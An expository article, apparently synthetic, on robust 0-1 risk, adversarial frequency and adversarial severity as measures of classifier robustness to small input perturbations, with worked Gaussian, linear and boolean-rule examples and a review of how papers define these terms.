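# Robust 0-1 Risk and Adversarial Frequency as Measures of Classifier Robustness

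## Classifiers, error rates and small changes to inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. People who build classifiers mostly judge them by how often they give wrong answers on ordinary inputs. Many classifiers that rarely do so still give wrong answers when someone alters the input slightly, sometimes by less than a person would notice. Robust 0-1 risk is the probability that the classifier gives a wrong answer on a random input, either as it stands or after some permitted small change. Adversarial frequency is the probability that some permitted small change to a random input makes the classifier switch its answer, whether or not the original answer was right. Nobody can measure either one exactly by testing, because a test covers only finitely many inputs and a search for harmful changes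 around each input can miss some.

### Standard risk and the test set

Seldin (2025) describes the usual setting in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. It starts from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. This population distribution, which nobody knows in full, represents everything the classifier $f$ will receive in use and how often each case occurs.

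The 0-1 loss scores a single answer. It is 1 if $f(x) \neq y$ and 0 if $f(x) = y$. Standard risk is the expected value of that loss over the population:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big] = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

The two expressions agree because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of cases where it is 1. A classifier that mislabels 4 inputs in every 100 has a standard risk of 0.04.

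The 0-1 loss counts all mistakes equally, which is convenient but sometimes wrong. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, but the 0-1 loss counts each as one error. Any measure built on the 0-1 loss, including robust 0-1 risk, has this limitation.

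Since $D$ is unknown, evaluators estimate the risk from a test set of $n$ labelled inputs drawn independently from the population. The estimate is the share of these inputs that the classifier mislabels. If it mislabels 500 of 10,000, the estimated standard risk is 5% and the estimated accuracy, which is one minus the risk, is 95%. If the builder fixed the classifier before looking at the test set, it mislabels each test input with probability $R(f)$, independently of the others. The observed share of errors is therefore an unbiased estimate, which means that it may be too high or too low on a particular test set but equals $R(f)$ on average over many test sets.

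The classifier must be fixed beforehand for the estimate to be unbiased. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest example in its training data. It makes no errors on the training data, because the closest example to each point is the point itself, but its risk on new inputs is usually above zero. A milder version of the problem arises when someone tries many classifiers on one test set and keeps the best. Seldin points out that calling data a "test set" does not make the estimate unbiased if the data has already helped to choose the classifier.

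Standard risk is an average, even when it is known exactly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. This matters for adversarial examples because they are inputs that someone has deliberately searched for.

### An image that changes from panda to gibbon

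The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a photograph of a panda by moving every number in the image up or down by the same tiny amount, using the parameters of an image classifier called GoogLeNet to calculate the direction for each number. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the figure caption as reprinted in the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*.

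The change was about as small as a digital image can express. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Goodfellow and colleagues' change was roughly one step on that scale. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, put it slightly below one step, so that a standard 8-bit file could not store the altered panda.

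An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a classifier err, usually by slightly altering a natural input. Elsayed and colleagues caution that the alteration need not be invisible. They tested whether such images could also mislead people who saw them for about 70 milliseconds, using changes of 32 steps on the 0–255 scale. Viewers could notice these changes on the screen, but a person with unlimited time would still have named the same animal or vegetable. As in most work on image classifiers, they decided what counts as an error by assuming that the altered image keeps the label people gave the original.

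### Measuring the size of a change

To make "a small alteration" measurable, the evaluator has to specify which alterations count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) do this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by fixing a set of admissible perturbations, the changes that a robust classifier must withstand. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each number in the input $x$, and the altered input is $x + \delta$. The set nearly always contains every $\delta$ up to some maximum size $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, with size measured by one of two norms.

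The L-infinity norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute value among its entries. The L2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an input of four numbers, the perturbation $(3, -4, 0, 0)$ has an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, while $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ has an L-infinity norm of 3 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{36} = 6$. The choice of norm therefore changes which perturbation counts as larger, and a limit of 3.5 on the L-infinity norm allows only the second, while a limit of 5.5 on the L2 norm allows only the first.

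For images, researchers usually divide the stored values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 of the 255 steps, independently of the others. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an admissible perturbation can change 3,072 values at once.

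*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses this L-infinity budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, and has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking with an L2 budget of 0.5. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single colour value by half its range stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

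A budget is almost meaningless without its norm and scale, and budgets in older papers need particular care. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016), which proposed adversarial frequency, used an L-infinity budget of 20 on the 0–255 scale, two and a half times the present CIFAR-10 figure. For images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale. They defended this by saying that each pixel in those images is effectively either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

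### Why standard risk cannot reveal robustness

Standard risk depends only on what a classifier does at inputs that occur in the population. Suppose the population contains just two inputs, 0 with label A and 1 with label B, each occurring half the time. One classifier answers A below 0.5 and B otherwise, and another answers A below 0.01 and B otherwise. Both have a standard risk of zero, so no test set drawn from this population can distinguish them. If inputs can change by up to 0.1, the first classifier still makes no errors, but the second fails on half the population, because raising 0 to 0.01 changes its answer to B.

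Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built a less artificial version in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Each image contains one line on a plain background, vertical in class 1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel is also brighter by a small constant $a$ in class 1 and darker by $a$ in class −1. A linear classifier can make no errors by adding up the pixels and comparing the total with a threshold, but it relies on brightness and does not use the line. With $d$ pixels, an L2 change of $\sqrt{d}\,a$ flips its output. In their four-pixel example this is 0.1, while the line differs from the background by 1. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction also makes no errors, and flipping its output requires a substantial change to the line.

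No error-free linear classifier is more robust on this task than the one that sums the pixels, so the weakness does not come from careless training. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that "risk and adversarial robustness are two distinct properties of a classifier". A classifier can also be robust but useless, as when it gives every input the same label and no perturbation can change its output.

Something similar can happen with real photographs because they fill so little of the space of possible images. Almost any random grid of colour values looks like static. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes how the boundary between two classes may separate the actual photographs cleanly, yet run very close to them as it continues into the surrounding space, where no photographs lie. A small change can then move a photograph out of the region of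 natural images and across the boundary. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) observes that adversarial examples are compatible with a low standard risk as long as they have little total probability under the population distribution.

Ordinary noise in test images mostly misses these weak spots, as a linear classifier illustrates. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If each value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the contributions add up and the score shifts by about 9.6. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.17. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, here about 55. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a chosen change of the same size. Fawzi and colleagues prove that,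 for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers have disagreed about how much of their weakness this kind of summation explains.

Measurements on trained networks show that classifiers with similar accuracy on unaltered images can differ widely in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and under a stated attack, which is a procedure that searches for harmful perturbations. Croce and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models with standard accuracies of 94.78% and 95.74%. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 0.00% and the second 82.32%. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*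 (2026) lists two classifiers that both label 75.3% of the same 1,000 images correctly, but have robust accuracies of 38.8% and 47.0% at a budget of 4/255. A third classifier labels 75.0% of the unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 53.6% at the same budget.

Choosing a classifier by standard accuracy alone can also rule out models built to be robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 99.50% of test images correctly. The most robust of the 98 models in the L-infinity ranking labels 93.6% correctly, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Its standard error rate of 6.4% does not include another 18 images in every 100 that it labels correctly when they are unaltered but mislabels under attack.

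To count those images, the evaluator has to examine the neighbourhood of each input as well as the input itself. Mądry and colleagues include this step in their definition of risk. For every input drawn from the population, an adversary picks the admissible perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the loss is calculated on the perturbed input.

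## Defining robust 0-1 risk and adversarial frequency

### The worst case under the 0-1 loss

Under the 0-1 loss the adversary's problem is simple, because the loss at any perturbed input is either 0 or 1. If at least one admissible perturbation gets a wrong label out of the classifier, the highest loss around that input is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this highest value the robust 0-1 loss. Robust 0-1 risk is its expected value over the population:

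$$R_{\text{rob}}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\,\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary sees each input before choosing a perturbation for it. An adversary limited to a single perturbation for the whole population could do no better and would usually do worse. The label $y$ is always that of the original input, even if the perturbed input looks like another class.

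Robust risk is never below standard risk, because the zero perturbation is admissible and so any input the classifier already mislabels counts as a failure. The two are equal when the budget is zero. A larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust risk never decreases as $\varepsilon$ grows.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, give an equivalent geometric description. For each class, they take the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to any other class and enlarge it by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Robust risk is the probability that an input from the class falls in the enlarged set, averaged over classes weighted by their frequency, provided the enlarged set is measurable.

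### Pointwise robustness and adversarial frequency

Adversarial frequency makes no use of the correct label. Bastani and colleagues build the measure from a distance. They call $f$ $(x,\varepsilon)$-robust if it gives $x+\delta$ the same label as $x$ for every $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. They measure size in the L-infinity norm, but any norm would do. Pointwise robustness is the budget at which this property starts to fail:

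$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\varepsilon\ge 0:\ f\text{ is not }(x,\varepsilon)\text{-robust}\}.$$

The symbol inf, for infimum, means the greatest lower bound of a set. The definition uses it because the set may have no minimum. Suppose a classifier labels numbers B from 0.5 upwards and A below 0.5. Decreasing the input 0.7 by 0.2 gives 0.5, which is still labelled B, but any larger decrease changes the label to A. There is therefore no smallest label-changing perturbation, but the infimum exists, and the pointwise robustness is 0.2.

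Adversarial frequency is then the probability that a random input has pointwise robustness within the budget:

$$\mathrm{AF}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

As a function of $\varepsilon$, adversarial frequency is the cumulative distribution function of pointwise robustness, because it gives the probability that pointwise robustness is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a population consists of five equally likely images whose pointwise robustness is 1, 3, 8, 12 and 30 steps on the 0–255 scale. The adversarial frequency is 0% below a budget of 1, 20% from 1, 40% from 3, 60% from 8, 80% from 12 and 100% from 30. The full curve shows all five distances, but a single point on it shows only what share of them are at or below one budget.

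This formula differs slightly from the description "some admissible perturbation changes the label". The input 0.7 satisfies $\rho\le 0.2$, but no perturbation of size 0.2 or less changes its label. The two differ only for inputs whose distance from a label change is exactly $\varepsilon$, and such inputs normally have probability zero in a population spread continuously over its range. The rest of the section ignores these inputs.

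Robust risk is also a cumulative distribution function, but of the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the classifier does not label $y$. This distance is zero for a mislabelled input. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) plots robust risk as a "robustness curve", which starts at the standard risk, and adversarial frequency as a "margin curve", which starts at zero.

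Comparing classifiers at a single budget can mislead, because their curves may cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks at different L-infinity budgets. At 1/255, a network produced by adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images, failed on 38% of test images, against 43% for a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The adversarially trained network did worse at larger budgets, failing on 68% against 57% at 4/255 and 92% against 73% at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are a population and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust risk throughout one set and the higher throughout the other. A claim that one classifier is "more robust" than another should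 therefore specify the budget, unless its curve is lower at every budget.

### Adversarial severity

Adversarial frequency does not distinguish an input that fails after a change of one step from an input that fails only at the edge of the budget. Bastani and colleagues add adversarial severity for this purpose. It is the average pointwise robustness among the inputs that fail within the budget:

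$$\mathrm{AS}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x)\ \big|\ \rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

In the population of five images, a budget of 8 steps covers the distances 1, 3 and 8, so the severity is 4 steps. Smaller values are worse because smaller perturbations are enough to change the prediction. The name suggests the opposite, and published descriptions add to the confusion. Bastani and colleagues describe a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie about $\varepsilon$ away as having "low adversarial severity", although its numerical value is high. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) repeats that phrase shortly after explaining that a smaller value indicates a less robust model. Giving the number and stating that smaller is worse is safer than calling severity high or low.

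Severity contains nothing that is not already in the frequency curve. Writing the average as an integral gives

$$\mathrm{AS}(f,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\mathrm{AF}(f,\varepsilon)}\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{AF}(f,t)\,dt.$$

For the five images, the area under the curve up to 8 is $0.2\times 2+0.4\times 5=2.4$. Dividing by 0.6 gives 4, and $8-4=4$, as before. If two classifiers have the same frequency at $\varepsilon$, the one whose curve rose earlier has the larger area and therefore the smaller severity, which is worse.

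Comparing severity between classifiers with different frequencies can be very misleading. Suppose an improvement moves the third image's distance from 8 steps to 9 and changes nothing else. The adversarial frequency at 8 falls from 60% to 40%, but the severity appears to worsen, falling from 4 to 2, because the average no longer includes the mildest failure. Bastani and colleagues therefore treat frequency as the more important measure and recommend severity for separating networks with similar frequencies.

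Averaging over all inputs would avoid the cut-off. Fawzi and colleagues had already measured robustness this way, and *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) calls such an average, without the condition $\rho\le\varepsilon$, adversarial severity. But this average also depends on how robust the already robust inputs are. In the population of five images, it is 10.8 steps. If the most robust image went from 30 steps to 80, the average would nearly double to 20.8, although the classifier would be as vulnerable as before at every budget below 30.

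### How robust risk and adversarial frequency are related

Call an input changeable if some admissible perturbation changes the classifier's label for it. Every input is then either correct or wrong as it stands, and either changeable or unchangeable. A wrong input always counts towards robust risk, because the adversary can leave it alone. A correct input counts exactly when it is changeable, since any label other than the classifier's own is then an incorrect one. Hence

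$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[\text{wrong}]+\Pr[\text{correct and changeable}].$$

The first term is the standard risk $R$. Zhang and colleagues call the second the boundary error because it comes from correctly labelled inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, the border between regions that the classifier labels differently.

Adversarial frequency covers all changeable inputs:

$$\mathrm{AF}=\Pr[\text{wrong and changeable}]+\Pr[\text{correct and changeable}].$$

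Subtracting this from the equation for robust risk cancels the correct and changeable inputs, and leaves

$$R_{\text{rob}}-\mathrm{AF}=\Pr[\text{wrong}]-\Pr[\text{wrong and changeable}]=\Pr[\text{wrong and unchangeable}].$$

A probability cannot be negative, and the wrong and unchangeable inputs are a subset of the wrong ones. The gap therefore lies between zero and the standard risk:

$$0\ \le\ R_{\text{rob}}-\mathrm{AF}\ \le\ R.$$

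The gap between robust risk and adversarial frequency comes from inputs that the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout their neighbourhood. If it labels a photograph of a cat "dog" throughout the neighbourhood, the photograph adds to robust risk but not to adversarial frequency. The gap equals $R$ when the budget is zero, and it never increases as the budget grows, because a label that can be changed within a small budget can also be changed within a larger one.

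The two measures are equal when the classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs or, more generally, when every input it misclassifies has a point within $\varepsilon$ that it labels differently. They are nearly equal when the standard risk is small. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 0.5%, they differ by at most half a percentage point. The difference can be larger for models trained to be robust. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison mislabels 6.4% of unaltered test images and fails on 24.72% under attack. If the attack found every failure that exists, the model's adversarial frequency on those images is between about 18.3% and 24.7%.

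#### Two Gaussian classes on a line

We can compute all these quantities in an example where each input is a single number. Half of the inputs belong to class −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, written $N(-2,1)$. The other half belong to class +1 and follow $N(2,1)$. The classifier outputs +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and the budget is 0.5. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

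By symmetry, we need only consider class +1. The classifier mislabels inputs from this class when they fall below 0, two standard deviations under the mean, so the standard risk is $\Phi(-2)=2.28\%$. The adversary can lower an input by 0.5, so every input below 0.5 can be misclassified, and the robust risk is $\Phi(-1.5)=6.68\%$. The adversary can change the label of inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, so the adversarial frequency is $\Phi(-1.5)-\Phi(-2.5)=6.06\%$. The difference between robust risk and adversarial frequency is the probability that an input falls below −0.5, which is $\Phi(-2.5)=0.62\%$. The table shows where 100,000 inputs from both classes would fall on average.

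| Answer on the original input | Can a perturbation change it? | Counted in standard risk | Counted in adversarial frequency | Counted in robust 0-1 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (93,319 inputs) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct (4,406 inputs) | Yes | 0 | 4,406 | 4,406 |
| Wrong (1,654 inputs) | Yes | 1,654 | 1,654 | 1,654 |
| Wrong (621 inputs) | No | 621 | 0 | 621 |
| Total (100,000 inputs) | | 2,275 | 6,060 | 6,681 |

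With only two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. The adversary has no reason to do this for the 1,654 misclassified inputs whose predictions can be changed, but adversarial frequency includes them because it measures how often a prediction can be changed, whether or not the change corrects an error. The severity in this example is about 0.26, slightly more than half the budget, because inputs are more common further from the threshold. The gap between the two measures falls to 0.13% at a budget of 1 and to 0.003% at a budget of 2.

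Dobriban and colleagues point out that letting the adversary move each input by $\varepsilon$ towards the threshold has the same effect on the error rate as moving both class means inward by $\varepsilon$. The robust risk at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is thus the standard risk of the same classifier on the classes $N(-1.5,1)$ and $N(1.5,1)$, which are easier to confuse.

#### One name for two quantities

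Researchers use both conventions, often without commenting on the choice. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a model as robust at an input if its output stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, so the share of inputs that fail is the adversarial frequency. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) requires the model to predict the correct label throughout the neighbourhood, which makes the share that fail the robust 0-1 risk.

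Some papers use one name for both quantities. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* describes adversarial frequency as the formal version of accuracy on worst-case inputs, and Bastani and colleagues say that it corresponds to accuracy on adversarial examples. Worst-case accuracy is one minus robust risk, so these descriptions are exact only if there are no misclassified inputs whose predicted label is the same under every allowed perturbation. Göpfert and colleagues present their label-change measure as one that excludes inputs the model misclassifies before any perturbation, but their formula still includes such inputs when they lie near a decision boundary.

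In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) use clearer names, calling adversarial frequency "prediction-change risk" and robust 0-1 risk "corrupted-instance risk". They distinguish both from error-region risk, which compares the classifier's output on the perturbed input with that input's own true label.

Mixing up the definitions can also give the wrong value for the robust risk. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) follows Zhang and colleagues in restricting the boundary error to correctly classified inputs. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes the boundary error in words as the probability that predictions change under perturbation, and adds it to the standard risk to get the robust risk. Taken literally, that counts misclassified inputs twice if their predictions can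 change. In the Gaussian example, the sum would be about 8.3%, while the robust risk is 6.68%.

The sum is still useful as an upper limit. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, prove that $R_{\text{rob}}\le R+\mathrm{AF}$. If the label of a perturbed input differs from $y$, then either the original label was wrong or the perturbation changed it, and the probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Since robust risk is also at least as large as each measure separately,

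$$\max(R,\mathrm{AF})\ \le\ R_{\text{rob}}\ \le\ R+\mathrm{AF}.$$

Someone who knows the standard risk and the adversarial frequency therefore knows the robust risk to within the smaller of the two.

Splitting robust risk this way is useful because only the standard risk requires correct labels. One can estimate adversarial frequency on unlabelled images, and Zhai and colleagues use this in training. They hid the labels of all but 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained only on perturbed versions of the 10,000 labelled images had a robust accuracy of 37.48% on the test set. Adding a penalty for unstable predictions on the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy to 42.48%, while standard accuracy fell from 73.79% to 73.35%. With all 50,000 labels and no penalty, robust accuracy was 49.99%.

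### An exact formula for linear classifiers

For most networks, the maximum in the definition of robust risk takes too much computation to find exactly, but for linear classifiers it has a simple formula. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the classifier output the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $w\cdot x$ is the sum of the entries of the input $x$, each multiplied by its weight. The margin of an input is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

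A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,(w\cdot\delta)$, and the adversary wants this change to be as negative as possible. Under an L-infinity budget, feature $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon$ and so can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$. Every feature can do this at once, because the budget limits each separately. The largest possible reduction is therefore

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\dots+|w_d|)=\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

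where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. This is where the shift of 9.6 for the 3,072-input classifier came from. Its weights have an L1 norm of 307.2, and the budget was 8/255.

Under an L2 budget the best the adversary can do is to move straight along the weight vector, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. In general the reduction is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is defined as the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over perturbations of size 1. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual. The worst-case margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and so

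$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr\big[y(w\cdot x+b)\le\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big],\qquad \mathrm{AF}=\Pr\big[|w\cdot x+b|\le\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big].$$

The pointwise robustness of an input is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_*$. With weights $(3,4)$ and a score of 35, it is $35/7=5$ in the L-infinity norm and $35/5=7$ in the L2 norm. Lowering both features by 5 brings the score to zero, since $3\times5+4\times5=35$.

#### One hundred weak features

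The same formula shows that a classifier with a low standard risk can have a very high robust risk. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each input has 100 independent features. Every feature has variance 1, with mean 0.2 in class +1 and mean −0.2 in class −1. A single feature barely separates the classes, since their means differ by only 0.4 standard deviations. The classifier gives every feature a weight of 1 and predicts the sign of their sum.

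For either class the margin follows a normal distribution with mean $100\times0.2=20$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{100}=10$. An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the adversary subtract $100\varepsilon$, because the L1 norm of the weights is 100. The robust risk is the probability that what remains is not positive:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{100\varepsilon-20}{10}\right)=\Phi(10\varepsilon-2).$$

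With an L2 budget the adversary can subtract only $10\varepsilon$, and the formula becomes $\Phi(\varepsilon-2)$.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Robust risk, L-infinity budget | Robust risk, L2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 4.5% |

The classifier has the same standard risk as in the one-dimensional example because the sum of the features divided by 10 again follows $N(2,1)$ or $N(-2,1)$. But changing every feature by $\varepsilon$ shifts this scaled sum by $10\varepsilon$, so the L-infinity adversary has ten times the effect. At a budget of 0.2, the adversary can cancel the difference between the classes, and the classifier does no better than chance. At 0.3, the adversary can reverse the difference, and the classifier fails on most inputs, even though each feature moves by less than a third of its standard deviation.

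Theoretical work often replaces the exact probability with a simpler upper bound. Zhai and colleagues quote a bound that subtracts the same multiple of the dual norm but uses an exponential function instead of $\Phi$. In this example, it gives an upper limit of 60.7% for the robust risk at 0.1, while the true value is 15.9%.

The two columns in the table come from the same curve at different scales. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the $\varepsilon$ axis. This does not hold when the boundary is curved. In their example, the boundary is a parabola and the points all lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a budget of 1, while the L-infinity curve rises in several steps because the points are at different L-infinity distances. So for a deep network, the curve in one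 norm does not determine the curve in another.

### A classifier that never changes its answer

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has infinite pointwise robustness everywhere and an adversarial frequency of zero at every budget. Its severity is undefined because there are no failures to average over. Ranking classifiers by adversarial frequency alone would therefore place it first or tied for first.

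A constant classifier's robust risk equals its standard risk, since all its mistakes are unchangeable, and the gap between robust risk and adversarial frequency is then as large as it can be. With two equally common classes the robust risk is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. The figure is much lower when one class dominates. If 99% of messages are legitimate, a filter that never flags anything has a robust risk of only 1%. Robust risk therefore penalises a useless classifier only as much as standard 0-1 risk does.

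With a large enough budget, even robust risk can be lower for the constant classifier than for an accurate one. The classifier that sums 100 weak features labels 97.7% of unperturbed inputs correctly, but at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 its robust risk is 84.1%, against 50% for a constant answer. Zhang and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between −1 and +1 over consecutive stretches of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that matches this pattern perfectly has a standard risk of zero but a robust risk of 100%, because a move of at most $\varepsilon$ takes any input into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust risk of 50%, the lowest possible here. The perfect classifier still gives the correct label for each input's new position. Its robust risk is 100% only because the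 definition uses the label of the original input.

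## Which changes are allowed and which label counts as correct

Zhang and colleagues' perfect classifier has a robust risk of 100% because its predictions are compared with the original label and the budget is large enough to move an input to a point where a different label is correct. Changing either the label or the budget would give a different figure for the same classifier.

### Three labels to compare the output with

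Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by the label with which they compare the output on the perturbed input. Let $c(x)$ be the correct label of any input $x$, including inputs that never occur in the population. The three measures are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adversarial frequency:}\quad & \Pr\big[\exists\,\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\\
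\text{robust 0-1 risk:}\quad & \Pr\big[\exists\,\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\big]\\
\text{error-region risk:}\quad & \Pr\big[\exists\,\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq c(x+\delta)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The error region is the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels. Error-region risk is the probability that a random input lies within $\varepsilon$ of that set. Like robust risk, it equals the standard risk when $\varepsilon = 0$.

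The three measures agree under two assumptions. If the classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, then $f(x)=c(x)$ and adversarial frequency equals robust risk. If no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, then $c(x+\delta)=c(x)$ and robust risk equals error-region risk. Diochnos and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable when an image classifier is accurate and people cannot see the changes, but they show that neither holds in general.

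Their example uses monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" if every bit on some list is 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose inputs are four random bits, the correct answer is "yes" only for 1111, and the classifier has learned exactly this rule. An adversary who may flip one bit can change the answer for 1111 from "yes" to "no", and for 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 from "no" to "yes". The other eleven inputs contain at least two zeros, so their answer stays "no". Adversarial frequency and robust risk are therefore both 5/16. Error-region risk is zero because the correct answer changes whenever the classifier's does. With two flips, the first two measures rise to 11/16, and with four they reach 100%, while error-region risk remains zero.

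Error-region risk can also be the highest of the three. Suppose the correct rule requires only the first two bits to be 1, but the classifier still requires all four. It wrongly answers "no" to 1100, 1101 and 1110, so its standard risk is 3/16. With one flip, its adversarial frequency is still 5/16, since that depends only on the classifier. Its robust risk is 6/16, counting those three inputs plus 1111, 0111 and 1011. Its error-region risk is 10/16. For example, flipping the second bit of 1000 gives 1100, where the correct answer is "yes" but the classifier still answers "no". The other two measures don't count 1000 as a failure, because no single flip changes the classifier's correct "no".

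Diochnos and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 100-bit inputs. They trained classifiers on correct rules of 30 different lengths, with 500 runs for each, and measured the average number of bit flips needed before an input counted as a failure. One learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in a training example whose correct answer is "yes". If the correct rule has 20 bits or more, fewer than one random input in 900,000 is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and FIND-S returns the 100-bit rule it started with.

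This rule is almost always right, because "yes" is so rare. About half of an input's 100 bits are 0, so changing the rule's answer takes about 50 flips. Reaching an input that the rule mislabels only requires switching on the bits of the correct rule, which takes about 10 flips if the correct rule has 20 bits. The learned rule therefore appears about five times as robust under the first two definitions as under the error-region definition. When the correct rule had at most eight bits, FIND-S learned it exactly, so no number of flips could produce an error.

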